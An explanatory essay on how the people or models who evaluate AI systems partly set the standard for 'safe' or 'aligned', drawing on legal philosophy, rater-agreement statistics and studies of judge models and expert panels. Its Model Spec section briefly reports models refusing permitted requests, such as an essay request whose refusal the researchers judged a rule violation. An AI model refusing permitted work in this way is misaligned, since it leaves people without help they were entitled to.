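# How the choice of evaluators sets the standard for aligned AI

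## Why an open-ended safety criterion needs someone to judge it

Evaluating an AI system means checking whether it meets a stated criterion. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, check them for accuracy and skill, and also check whether they are "safe", "harmless" or "aligned" (roughly, whether they behave as people intend). An evaluator is any person, group or model whose judgment decides whether the system meets the criterion. The evaluator's decision, or verdict, can be a label, a grade, a ranking or a pass. Whoever appoints the evaluators has some influence over what "safe" comes to mean, and how much influence they have depends first on how the criterion is worded.

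A safety criterion is open-ended when its wording does not settle which cases meet it. "Gives no harmful advice" is an example. When a user who has found a relative's empty painkiller packet asks what dose is fatal, someone has to judge whether an answer would be harmful, and two careful people can disagree while both following the criterion as written. An evaluator's discretion is this room to decide either way without breaking the written rule. The criterion "refuses all 200 listed prompts" leaves almost no discretion, because anyone with the list can send the prompts and count the refusals, and two people who do this separately will nearly always reach the same number.

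The list of 200 prompts still depends on judgment. Somebody chose the prompts, and somebody must decide whether a reply that declines and then supplies half the recipe is a refusal. But the people who drafted the list did most of the judging in advance, so a model can pass and still answer a harmful prompt they left out.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that "minimize harm" can cover physical injury alone, or emotional and reputational damage as well. In one of the paper's examples, the language model GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. When told of a virus lockdown outside, GPT-4 shut the doors and locked a couple in. When told later that some time had passed,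 it let them out, reasoning that longer confinement risked more harm than good. Both actions can reasonably be said to follow the first law.

### The open texture of rules

Lawyers met this problem long before AI developers did. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether it covers roller skates or electric toy cars, which share only some of a car's features. Hart called this the open texture of rules. An official applying the rule can only judge whether the new case is enough like the plain ones in the respects that matter. Hart held that this judgment need not be arbitrary but is in effect a choice.

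Hart argued that a better rule would not remove the need for judgment, because rule-makers cannot foresee every situation and so have not fully settled what they want. The people who banned cars from the park chose quiet over the convenience of motorists, but they never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. The official who rules on the toy car therefore also settles part of the rule's aim. Similarly, a developer that forbids "harmful advice" has decided not to help poisoners but may never have thought about the person holding the empty packet. Courts and AI developers both use ordinary language to steer decisions in situations that nobody has yet seen, a parallel that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) draws at length.

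Extra guidance on how to read a rule reduces uncertainty about how it applies but can't remove it, because the guidance is also written in general language that someone has to interpret. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) extends the point to every set of instructions in natural language, including those that developers now use to align models. Hart also warned against the opposite mistake of taking a few features of the plain case and applying them to every case. This gives certainty but settles future cases "in the dark", and a fixed list of prompts does the same.

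Lawmakers can leave a criterion open on purpose. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument about how officials should apply rules, rather than a claim about words. Hart noted that a legislature may require an industry to provide a "safe system" of work and leave an administrative body to specify, after hearing arguments, what counts as safe in that industry. Firm rules work best where almost nothing could outweigh the thing forbidden, as with killing. This is nearly true of a ban on working instructions for a nerve agent, but not of a ban on harmful medical advice.

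### Final rulings and infallible ones

Even when officials have to choose how a rule applies, the rule is not simply whatever they choose. Hart illustrated this with a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The players' own counts no longer affect the result, so in one sense the score is what the scorer says it is. Yet the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the ruling is wrong even though it stands.

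Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. The scorer in that game cannot make a mistake, because there is no correct score apart from the ruling. Hart thought that rulings in ordinary games and in law were final, meaning that nobody could overturn them, but not infallible, because they could still be wrong.

People who evaluate an AI system may apply a standard imperfectly, as when a correct verdict exists but they are too tired, biased or ill-informed to reach it. They may also make the standard, because no correct verdict exists until they rule. On Hart's account, each happens in some cases, and the two call for different remedies. Training, more time and a route of appeal all reduce mistakes, but they help much less where the criterion is open. There the appointer can rewrite the criterion, or choose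 evaluators knowing that the choice is part of the standard. The evaluator effect, meaning the part of a verdict that would change if other qualified evaluators judged the same system on the same criterion, can include both mistakes and standard-setting, so a gap between two panels is not enough by itself to tell which is at work.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked Hart on this ground. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, discusses Dworkin's example of a lieutenant and a sergeant. If the lieutenant orders the sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant must use judgment to apply the lieutenant's standard. Dworkin called this weak discretion. If the order is to pick any five men, the sergeant has strong discretion, because the lieutenant has set no standard for the choice. Dworkin held that theories like Hart's fail because they need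 strong discretion. Shiner replies that Dworkin never establishes that courts are free of binding standards in this way. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, also supports a milder reading of Hart, who in a 1956 essay placed discretion midway between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule.

Judging whether a model is "safe" is usually like choosing the "most experienced" soldier in a unit. A sergeant making that choice has to decide whether experience means years served or battles fought, but neither meaning would allow choosing a new recruit. An evaluator likewise has to decide what "safe" means, within the limits set by the word's ordinary meaning.

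Hart observed that a game survives a few bad rulings, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players accept it, they are playing a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. Precedent, published reasons and appeals give courts some protection against this. He et al. find that such safeguards are largely missing when developers train models on written principles.

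### Where evaluators enter, and who appoints them

Evaluators enter an AI system's life when somebody rates its outputs for training, attacks it, scores its tests or clears it for release.

Much of the rating is used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater, meaning a person paid or asked to label or compare outputs, picks the best one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much raters would favour an answer. The developer then adjusts the first model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher predicted scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The raters' choices define "harmless" without anyone having to write a definition, and the reward model extends that definition to prompts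 that no rater saw.

A model can also do the rating. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles, and a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle drawn at random. The evaluator is then a model that the developer chooses.

AI companies usually hire human raters through contractors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes partnerships with data work platforms that supply workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The groups can be small. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a paper on how researchers construct the "true" labels in their datasets, notes that OpenAI used 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers warned that these contractors were "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect.

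A red team is a group of people or models that tries to make a system fail so that the developer can find and fix the failures. Developers use both their own staff and outsiders. A product head at Anthropic told Axios that the company had tested Claude Fable 5 through both internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing before releasing it in June (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

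Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of the 5.1 models in-house, and also used findings from external evaluators in its risk judgments and launch decision. The conclusions often depend on a choice of wording. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace rare expert talent. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing doubts raised by recent incidents. Another team could have read the same evidence and kept "very low". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists internal and external experts among the sources for its risk assessments, and OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes asking outside assessors to review the company's methods, which is less direct than judging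 the model itself.

Having a final decision matters most at release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In Hart's terms, the advisers apply the scoring rule as best they can, but leadership is the scorer. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. A model may also need clearance more than once, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate controls for research, staff use and public release.

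In all of these cases the developer picks the evaluators, directly or through a contractor. The exceptions are groups such as the Future of Life Institute that grade companies without being invited, but a developer can ignore their grades.

### Is "aligned" an empty word until someone labels examples?

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) give the strongest version of the claim that evaluators make the standard in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. They borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a term with no fixed content that many groups can support because each gives it its own meaning. Deciding whose meaning prevails is an exercise of power. Almost nobody objects to AI that is "aligned with human values" while the phrase stays abstract. But training needs data, so somebody has to write the guidelines and hire the annotators (raters), and those choices determine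 whose values count.

Kirk and colleagues' survey of published practice supports this. For one red-teaming dataset, Anthropic's researchers wrote, "We do not define what 'harmful' means", and left the red team to decide. In another project they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts". One academic team asked annotators to what extent a text was aligned with a given human value. Kirk and colleagues call this approach descriptive. In the approach they call prescriptive, the developer writes detailed guidelines and asks raters to follow them. Google did that for its LaMDA chatbot, deriving its definition of safety from company principles, yet it still told annotators to use their common sense. The Chinese company Baidu defined its terms precisely for one of its chatbots, but agreement among its annotators was still low. Guidelines move only some of the discretion from the raters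 to whoever writes the guidelines.

The choice of labels matters even when nobody's values are at stake. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. The investigators regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained again, and accuracy rose to 92%. The right set of labels depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to know.

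Many cases are clear to any competent judge. Hart made this point about vague legal standards, noting that some extreme examples of a safe or unsafe system of work are identifiable from the start. Kirk and colleagues accept much of this. They expect disputes "at the margins, not the extremes", and they assume annotators already take for granted that a model should not try to harm life or property. A rater who marks a plan for poisoning a colleague as harmless is making a mistake rather than setting a standard, so it is too strong to call the criterion "empty".

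This reply is less reassuring than it seems, because developers rarely need a panel's opinion on the poisoning plan, and unclear cases make up much of the actual work. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites measurements in which a large share of training comparisons fell where the written principles conflicted or gave no answer. Raters may also disagree about which cases are plain. For Hart, plain cases are the familiar ones on which people generally agree, so a case can look plain to everyone in one group of raters even though another group would judge it differently.

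### Measuring how far evaluators agree

Inter-rater reliability is how much more evaluators agree on the same items than they would by chance. The simplest measure, the percentage of items on which they agree, can greatly overstate reliability. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 outputs as harmful, but only 5 outputs are on both lists. They agree on 90 of the 100, but because each rates 90 outputs as harmless, they would agree on about 82 by chance.

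Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement observed, D_o, with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels at random among the items, D_e:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

In the example, D_o is 0.10 and D_e is about 0.18, so alpha is about 0.45, which is much less reassuring than 90% agreement. Alpha works for categories, rankings and numerical scores, with any number of raters, even if some raters skipped items. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A negative value means that raters disagree more than expected by chance, as they might if two of them read the criterion in opposite ways.

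The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores, such as safety grades from 1 to 7. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that all raters give each item the same score and that the items differ. An ICC of 0 means that one rater's score for an item does not help predict another's. The true ICC cannot be negative, but a sample estimate can be when scores for the same item differ more than scores for different items. Readers usually treat a negative estimate as no reliability. Some published versions leave out the rater term, so they do not count it as disagreement when one rater is harsher than the others by a constant amount. Others describe the average of several raters' scores, which is more reliable than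 a single rater's score, so readers cannot interpret an ICC without knowing which version it is. The ICC also falls when the items are similar, even if the raters never differ by more than a point.

A high value of either coefficient shows only that the raters agree with one another, not that they are right. Raters who share a background, or who trained on the same guidelines, could reach an alpha of 0.9, and raters recruited elsewhere could also reach 0.9 while agreeing on different labels. A low value doesn't show whether the raters were careless or the criterion was open-ended.

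## Checking how much a written criterion leaves to the evaluator

Before choosing evaluators, an appointer should find out whether the choice could change the verdict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, developed a method that helps separate careless rating from real discretion. They first work out what a set of written principles implies about each pair of outputs, then look at which output the raters picked.

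A medical question shows how much a list of principles can leave to the rater. A user tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate, and asks why. The rater has three principles to apply: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. A rater who ranks accuracy first, referral second and anxiety last prefers a reply that sends the user to a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. A rater who ranks referral first, anxiety second and accuracy last prefers one that still sends the user to a doctor but promises that they will soon feel better. A rater who ranks anxiety first, accuracy second and referral last prefers one that assures the user that they are healthy and only need rest. All three can justify their choice from the same list, so a developer that publishes the list without ranking the principles leaves the choice of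 reply to the rater.

### Measuring discretion in existing labels

The method needs a list of principles and a set of output pairs that raters have already compared. For each pair, an "oracle" decides which output follows a given principle better, or that neither does. Buyl and colleagues argue that this takes less discretion than deciding which output is "safer" overall, at least for a specific principle such as "don't help with illegal activity". They used GPT-4o, a language model, as the oracle. Their 21 principles, including "be helpful" and "avoid harm", were the starting statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot.

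The oracle's answers put each pair in one of three groups. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours one output and none favours the other, which leaves the rater no discretion. It shows conflict if two principles favour different outputs, so the rater has to decide which one to follow. It shows indifference if no principle favours either output, so the rater can pick either.

Buyl and colleagues then measure how raters used their discretion. Arbitrariness is how often a rater went against a consensus:

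arbitrariness = consensus pairs where the rater picked the disfavoured output / consensus pairs where the rater picked either output

Supremacy covers the conflicts. For two principles c and d, it is the share of their conflicts in which the rater sided with c:

supremacy of c over d = conflicts between c and d where the rater sided with c / conflicts between c and d where the rater picked either output

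With 21 principles there are 210 such comparisons, so the researchers condense them into one priority weight per principle, much as chess ratings condense the results of many games. The weights are those that best predict the rater's choices under this formula:

probability of siding with c over d = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_c − w_d))

The predicted win rate for c is 50% when the weights are equal and about 73% when c leads by one point. The discrepancy between two evaluators is the share of principle pairs that they rank in opposite orders, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed ones.

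The researchers applied these measures to two public datasets of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted in roughly 15% to 20% of pairs. The table lists arbitrariness for the human raters and several models, along with each model's discrepancy from the human raters.

| Evaluator | Arbitrariness, hh-rlhf | Arbitrariness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
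|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

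"Arbitrariness" is a harsh term for what the human figures show, because neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it. A rater who went against the consensus may have been careless, or may have applied a sensible principle that is missing from the 21. The oracle may also have misread the pair. GPT-4o's score of under 1% mostly shows that it agrees with itself, since it was also the oracle. An appointer can get a figure that is easier to interpret by running the same test with the principles the raters will actually receive.

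The discrepancy figures matter more to someone choosing between evaluators. Reward models trained on the human labels ranked the principles much as the human raters did, but the language models trained with those reward models did not. Llama-3's discrepancy on hh-rlhf was 69.0% before RLHF and 71.2% after it. RLHF had trained the model to write answers, while the test measured how it compared them, so it may have learned more than the test could detect. On hh-rlhf, the human raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to rank supporting democracy, human rights and non-Western views near the top.

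In one conversation from hh-rlhf, a user wants to invent work experience to get a job as a lawyer and admits that their résumé is bad. One reply asks whether it is bad because the user hasn't done the things they claim. The other offers to help fix it. The human rater and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the question, and DeepSeek-V3 preferred the offer. Each reply had principles in its favour, so replacing Claude with DeepSeek as the rater would reverse the label even if the list of principles stayed the same.

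### Stress tests of published rules

Developers also publish rules far longer and more detailed than a list of 21 statements. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, includes examples and an order of priority. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for requests that such a document fails to settle. Language models wrote more than 410,000 user requests, each setting two values against each other, with the pairs drawn at random from a list of 3,307 values. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value, and the standard deviation of the scores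 measured how much the twelve disagreed.

The researchers then gave the full Model Spec to three judge models (language models that score or label other models' outputs) and asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.42. The judges would probably agree more on answers to ordinary requests, because the researchers designed these requests to be hard.

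Zhang and colleagues read the disputed answers and concluded that most disputes came from different readings of the Model Spec rather than from evaluators overlooking something. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied a detailed one. o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. Another user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the refusal, citing a passage that lets a model push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to it, citing a passage that lets users transform their own material.

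The groups that Buyl and colleagues define also appear here. The rules conflicted on some requests for risky information, because a helpful answer broke the safety rules and a refusal broke the instruction to assume good intentions. In another case, a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools. All five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer forms of protection. The judges passed every answer, although some were much more useful than others, because the Model Spec gave no basis for preferring one to another.

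Disagreement among the answering models was a good guide to where the rules were unclear. A majority of the judges failed all five answers on 0.7% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed least, and on 9.7% where they disagreed most. The second figure rose to 49.4% if an objection from any one judge was enough.

Changing the judge can also change a model's overall result. In *BMMS* (2026), three judge models graded GPT-4o on 40 probes of the hard constraints in OpenAI's specification. The main judge found violations in 14 probes (35.0%), a Google judge in 9 (22.5%) and an OpenAI judge in 17 (42.5%). Replacing the main judge with the Google judge made no difference for Anthropic's Haiku, since both found no violations. *SpecEval* (2025) also found that some judges were consistently stricter than others when applying three developers' specifications, with GPT-4.1 the strictest and Gemini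 2.0 Flash the most lenient.

### Reading AI rules as courts read statutes

He et al. borrowed methods from statutory interpretation, which courts use to decide what a law means. They turned each of 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a single rule and asked five judge models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with it. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of them.

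They measured disagreement by entropy, where p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With logarithms to base 2, a unanimous panel scores 0, a four-to-one split scores about 0.72, and an even split between two verdicts scores 1.

To reduce the disagreement, the researchers gave all five judges the same instruction on how to read the rule. They tested 12 such instructions, based on the theories and rules of thumb that courts use. A narrow reading keeps to the words of the rule, while a broad one follows its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no such instruction. Many of the 12 instructions reduced disagreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit. Without an instruction, the judges tended to read broadly, though this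 varied by model and rule. An appointer who doesn't specify how to interpret a rule therefore accepts the chosen evaluator's reading.

He and colleagues also had a model rewrite rules until interpreters agreed on them. Across 5,000 new conversations, the entropy for "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after the model changed the rule to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". A human reader might not find the new wording any clearer. The interpreters were a single model under 12 different instructions. The fall shows that this model now gives the same answer under all 12, but people or other models could still disagree.

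Evaluators can apply even a clear rule differently when they apply it alongside others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on 500 scenarios, using a simplified set of 57 Model Spec rules. Each judge applied every rule separately and also judged the full set at once. The paper counts a result as inconsistent when the verdict on the set doesn't match the separate verdicts, for instance when a judge found that a reply broke one rule but cleared it under the whole set. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules to 40–80% with all 57, and the judges were nearly always more lenient with the full set. In one scenario, a reply told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it applied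 only the rule against regulated advice, but not when it applied the whole set.

Some of this leniency may be legitimate. Courts read a statute as a whole, and one provision can properly soften another. Liao and colleagues accept this, but point out that a statute usually states which provision prevails, whereas the judge models were deciding this without disclosing it. Whoever appoints the evaluators should at least decide whether they will apply the rules one at a time or together, because that choice alone can change the verdict.

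### What narrows discretion, and what it costs

A definition narrows the evaluator's discretion by settling in advance what a word covers, so whoever writes the definition makes that choice instead. One of He and colleagues' rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewritten rule only forbade promoting or condoning them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a neutral account of the Atlantic slave trade satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, because it doesn't actively oppose slavery. He and colleagues warn that their method makes verdicts more consistent but doesn't ensure that they match what the rule-maker wanted.

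Ranking the principles settles conflicts between them. Liao and colleagues used a model to revise their 57 rules, and the two best revisions both added an explicit order of priority and exemptions for certain rules. These revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios newly consistent and only 4.0% newly inconsistent. Telling judges to work through every rule was less reliable, reducing inconsistency in three models but increasing it in two. A fixed ranking can still fit a new case badly. If a developer ranks accuracy first, referral second and avoiding anxiety last, every tired user gets the reply about brain tumours, including one with a severe fear of illness.

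Worked cases constrain evaluators less than a definition does and adapt more easily. Caputo proposes adding human decisions on particular cases, drawn from a range of contexts and cultures, to an AI constitution so that evaluators can reason from precedent as judges do. Evaluators would still have to decide which precedent a new case resembles, as Hart's official does with the toy car. In one Model Spec example, the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a precedent for a request to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All the OpenAI models refused that request, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusal broke the rules. Another evaluator could reject the comparison because a business plan for a legal product need not contain false medical claims.

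Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles leaves fewer pairs that no principle covers but probably creates more conflicts, while removing or narrowing the contested principles has the opposite effect. Turning prose into a checklist can also lose exceptions. When *BMMS* broke specifications into separate obligations, one prohibition lost a clause that exempted cases where obeying it would enable a worse harm. A judge who works from the shortened version will count those exempted cases as violations.

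Open wording lets a criterion adapt to unforeseen cases, and it may also help people with different aims agree on a text. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested the second claim on statements from four online public consultations in Taiwan and Austria. More ambiguous statements did not win more support across opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" responses, while opposition hardly changed. The paper estimated ambiguity with simulated raters, so the finding is tentative, but it gives a developer little reason to keep a safety criterion vague for the sake of consensus. Adaptability is a better reason where the appointer can't foresee the cases, and leaving the wording open makes the choice of evaluators more important.

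### Auditing a criterion before appointing anyone

Dong and colleagues also supply a measure that suits an audit. They ask each rater whether a rule permits a given case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater who thinks that the rule permits the case scores 1, one who thinks that it prohibits the case scores 0, and one who answers "neither" or "both" scores 0.5. If m is the average score across raters, then:

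disagreement on the case = 4 × m × (1 − m)

The result is 0 when all raters give the same clear answer and 1 when they split evenly. It is also 1 when every rater answers "neither", so the measure also detects cases the rule doesn't address. If 24 of 30 raters say that the rule permits the case and 6 say that it prohibits it, the result is 0.64. The rule's score is the average result over all the cases. The appointer can compare it only with scores from the same cases and raters.

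The test is cheap, at about $90 per policy. Dong and colleagues had 30 American adults apply each of 20 university speech policies to 20 real controversies, and paid each person $6 to cover two policies. Simulated raters cost less, but their scores correlated only moderately with the human ones (0.48), and asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked even less well.

An appointer could audit a criterion as follows:

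1. Write out the criterion exactly as evaluators will receive it, with any definitions, rankings and examples, and state whether they should apply its rules singly or together.
2. Collect 20 to 50 cases. Take most of them from the system's expected use, and add some where principles conflict or none seems to apply. Include cases from people who did not draft the criterion.
3. Recruit people from each group that might supply the evaluators, and have them judge the cases alone and give reasons. Put a few cases to them again some days later, because a person who reverses their own verdict may have been careless or unsure.
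4. Score the disagreement on each case and read the reasons behind the highest scores. Separate cases where someone missed a fact from those where principles conflict, no principle applies, or people read a word differently. Training helps with missed facts, but the other cases need a decision about the criterion.
5. Where the appointer already has a view, add it as a definition, a ranking or a decided case, and record who made the choice and why. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior* reports a similar call from Buyl and colleagues for datasets to document such choices. Test the new wording on fresh cases, and ask the drafters whether the verdicts match what they meant.
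6. Work out the final result, such as a pass or a fail, from each group's verdicts separately. If every group gives the same result by a clear margin, the choice between those groups matters little for this criterion. If the result changes, keep the disputed cases and put them to candidates before appointing anyone.

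## Choosing the members of an expert panel

An expert panel is a named group of people appointed for their knowledge to give a verdict. Suppose a company wants a panel to decide whether its chatbot responds safely to users who mention suicide. The company has to decide which field the experts should come from, who nominates the members, how many there are, which conflicts of interest disqualify someone, and whether the verdict is binding. It makes sense to decide these in that order, because each decision limits the later ones.

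Choosing which fields to recruit from sets much of the standard before anyone considers individual candidates. Psychiatrists train in assessing risk, crisis-line workers know what keeps a distressed caller talking, and people who have been suicidal know how a reply feels to read, so each group would notice different faults in the same answer. In September 2025 OpenAI's advisory group brought together specialists in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). Patients and their families would be another reasonable choice.

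The nominator matters because the views of well-known experts are public. A company can choose a strict or lenient psychiatrist depending on the grading it wants, and either appointment will look respectable. A larger panel reduces the effect of each member's habits, but it does not correct a habit that the whole pool shares.

Rules on conflicts of interest can easily exclude the developer's employees and shareholders. Harder cases include a researcher whose laboratory takes the developer's grants, a clinician who helped write the answers under review, and someone who has publicly committed to one view. A very strict rule can also leave too few qualified candidates, because many of the people who know large models best have worked for the companies that build them.

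If the company may ignore the panel's verdict, the panel only advises, and the company is still the scorer in Hart's sense. If the verdict is binding, the panel becomes the scorer, and the choice of members matters much more because nobody can overrule a badly chosen panel afterwards.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Even within one field, the choice of panel members can change the result. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated the same 360 chatbot answers. The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

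The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then scored every answer alone, without knowing which model had written it, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. The table gives the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores and the average score that each of the three gave.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
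|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
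| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor and an alpha below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions. Every factor fell below both thresholds. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC, but only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

The experts agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the model's limits and says when the user needs professional help. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a score of 2, while expert A's scores ran from 3 to 5. With a pass mark of 3, a developer using only A's scores would have passed nearly every answer, while one using only C's would have failed more than nine in ten.

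The alpha of −0.203 is probably negative because C gave almost every answer the same low mark. As a result, different experts' scores for one answer usually lay further apart than two scores picked at random from the whole set, which often came from the same expert. This is a simpler explanation than the one Jafari and colleagues give, which is roughly that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders.

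In interviews afterwards, C said that a high mark on boundaries required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values about the proper role of AI, which further discussion would not resolve. They are probably right about the two experts' beliefs, but a clearer rubric might still bring their scores closer together. The rubric required a "clear role statement" for a 4, which favours C's reading, but it didn't say whether a referral counts as such a statement. Whoever appoints the panel should try adding a sentence that settles this before looking for different experts.

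The interviews also brought out three broader outlooks:

- **Expert A**, a child and adolescent psychiatrist with four years of clinical experience, asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Answers that avoided direct harm usually did well even if they offered little else. A's overall average, 4.19, was the highest.
- **Expert B**, an adult psychiatrist with 13 years of experience, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. To B, a safe answer was a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. B's average was 3.76.
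- **Expert C**, who treats both adults and children and has eight years of experience, wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and to be plain about the model's limits. C's average, 3.64, was the lowest.

C was the panel's harshest judge of disclaimers but gave the highest scores of the three on the two harm factors. According to the paper's discussion, this means that C saw more danger, but the paper's rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm. If C followed the rubric, C was the most lenient judge of harm. Someone who had picked C for being strict would then have been wrong about the factors that matter most for safety.

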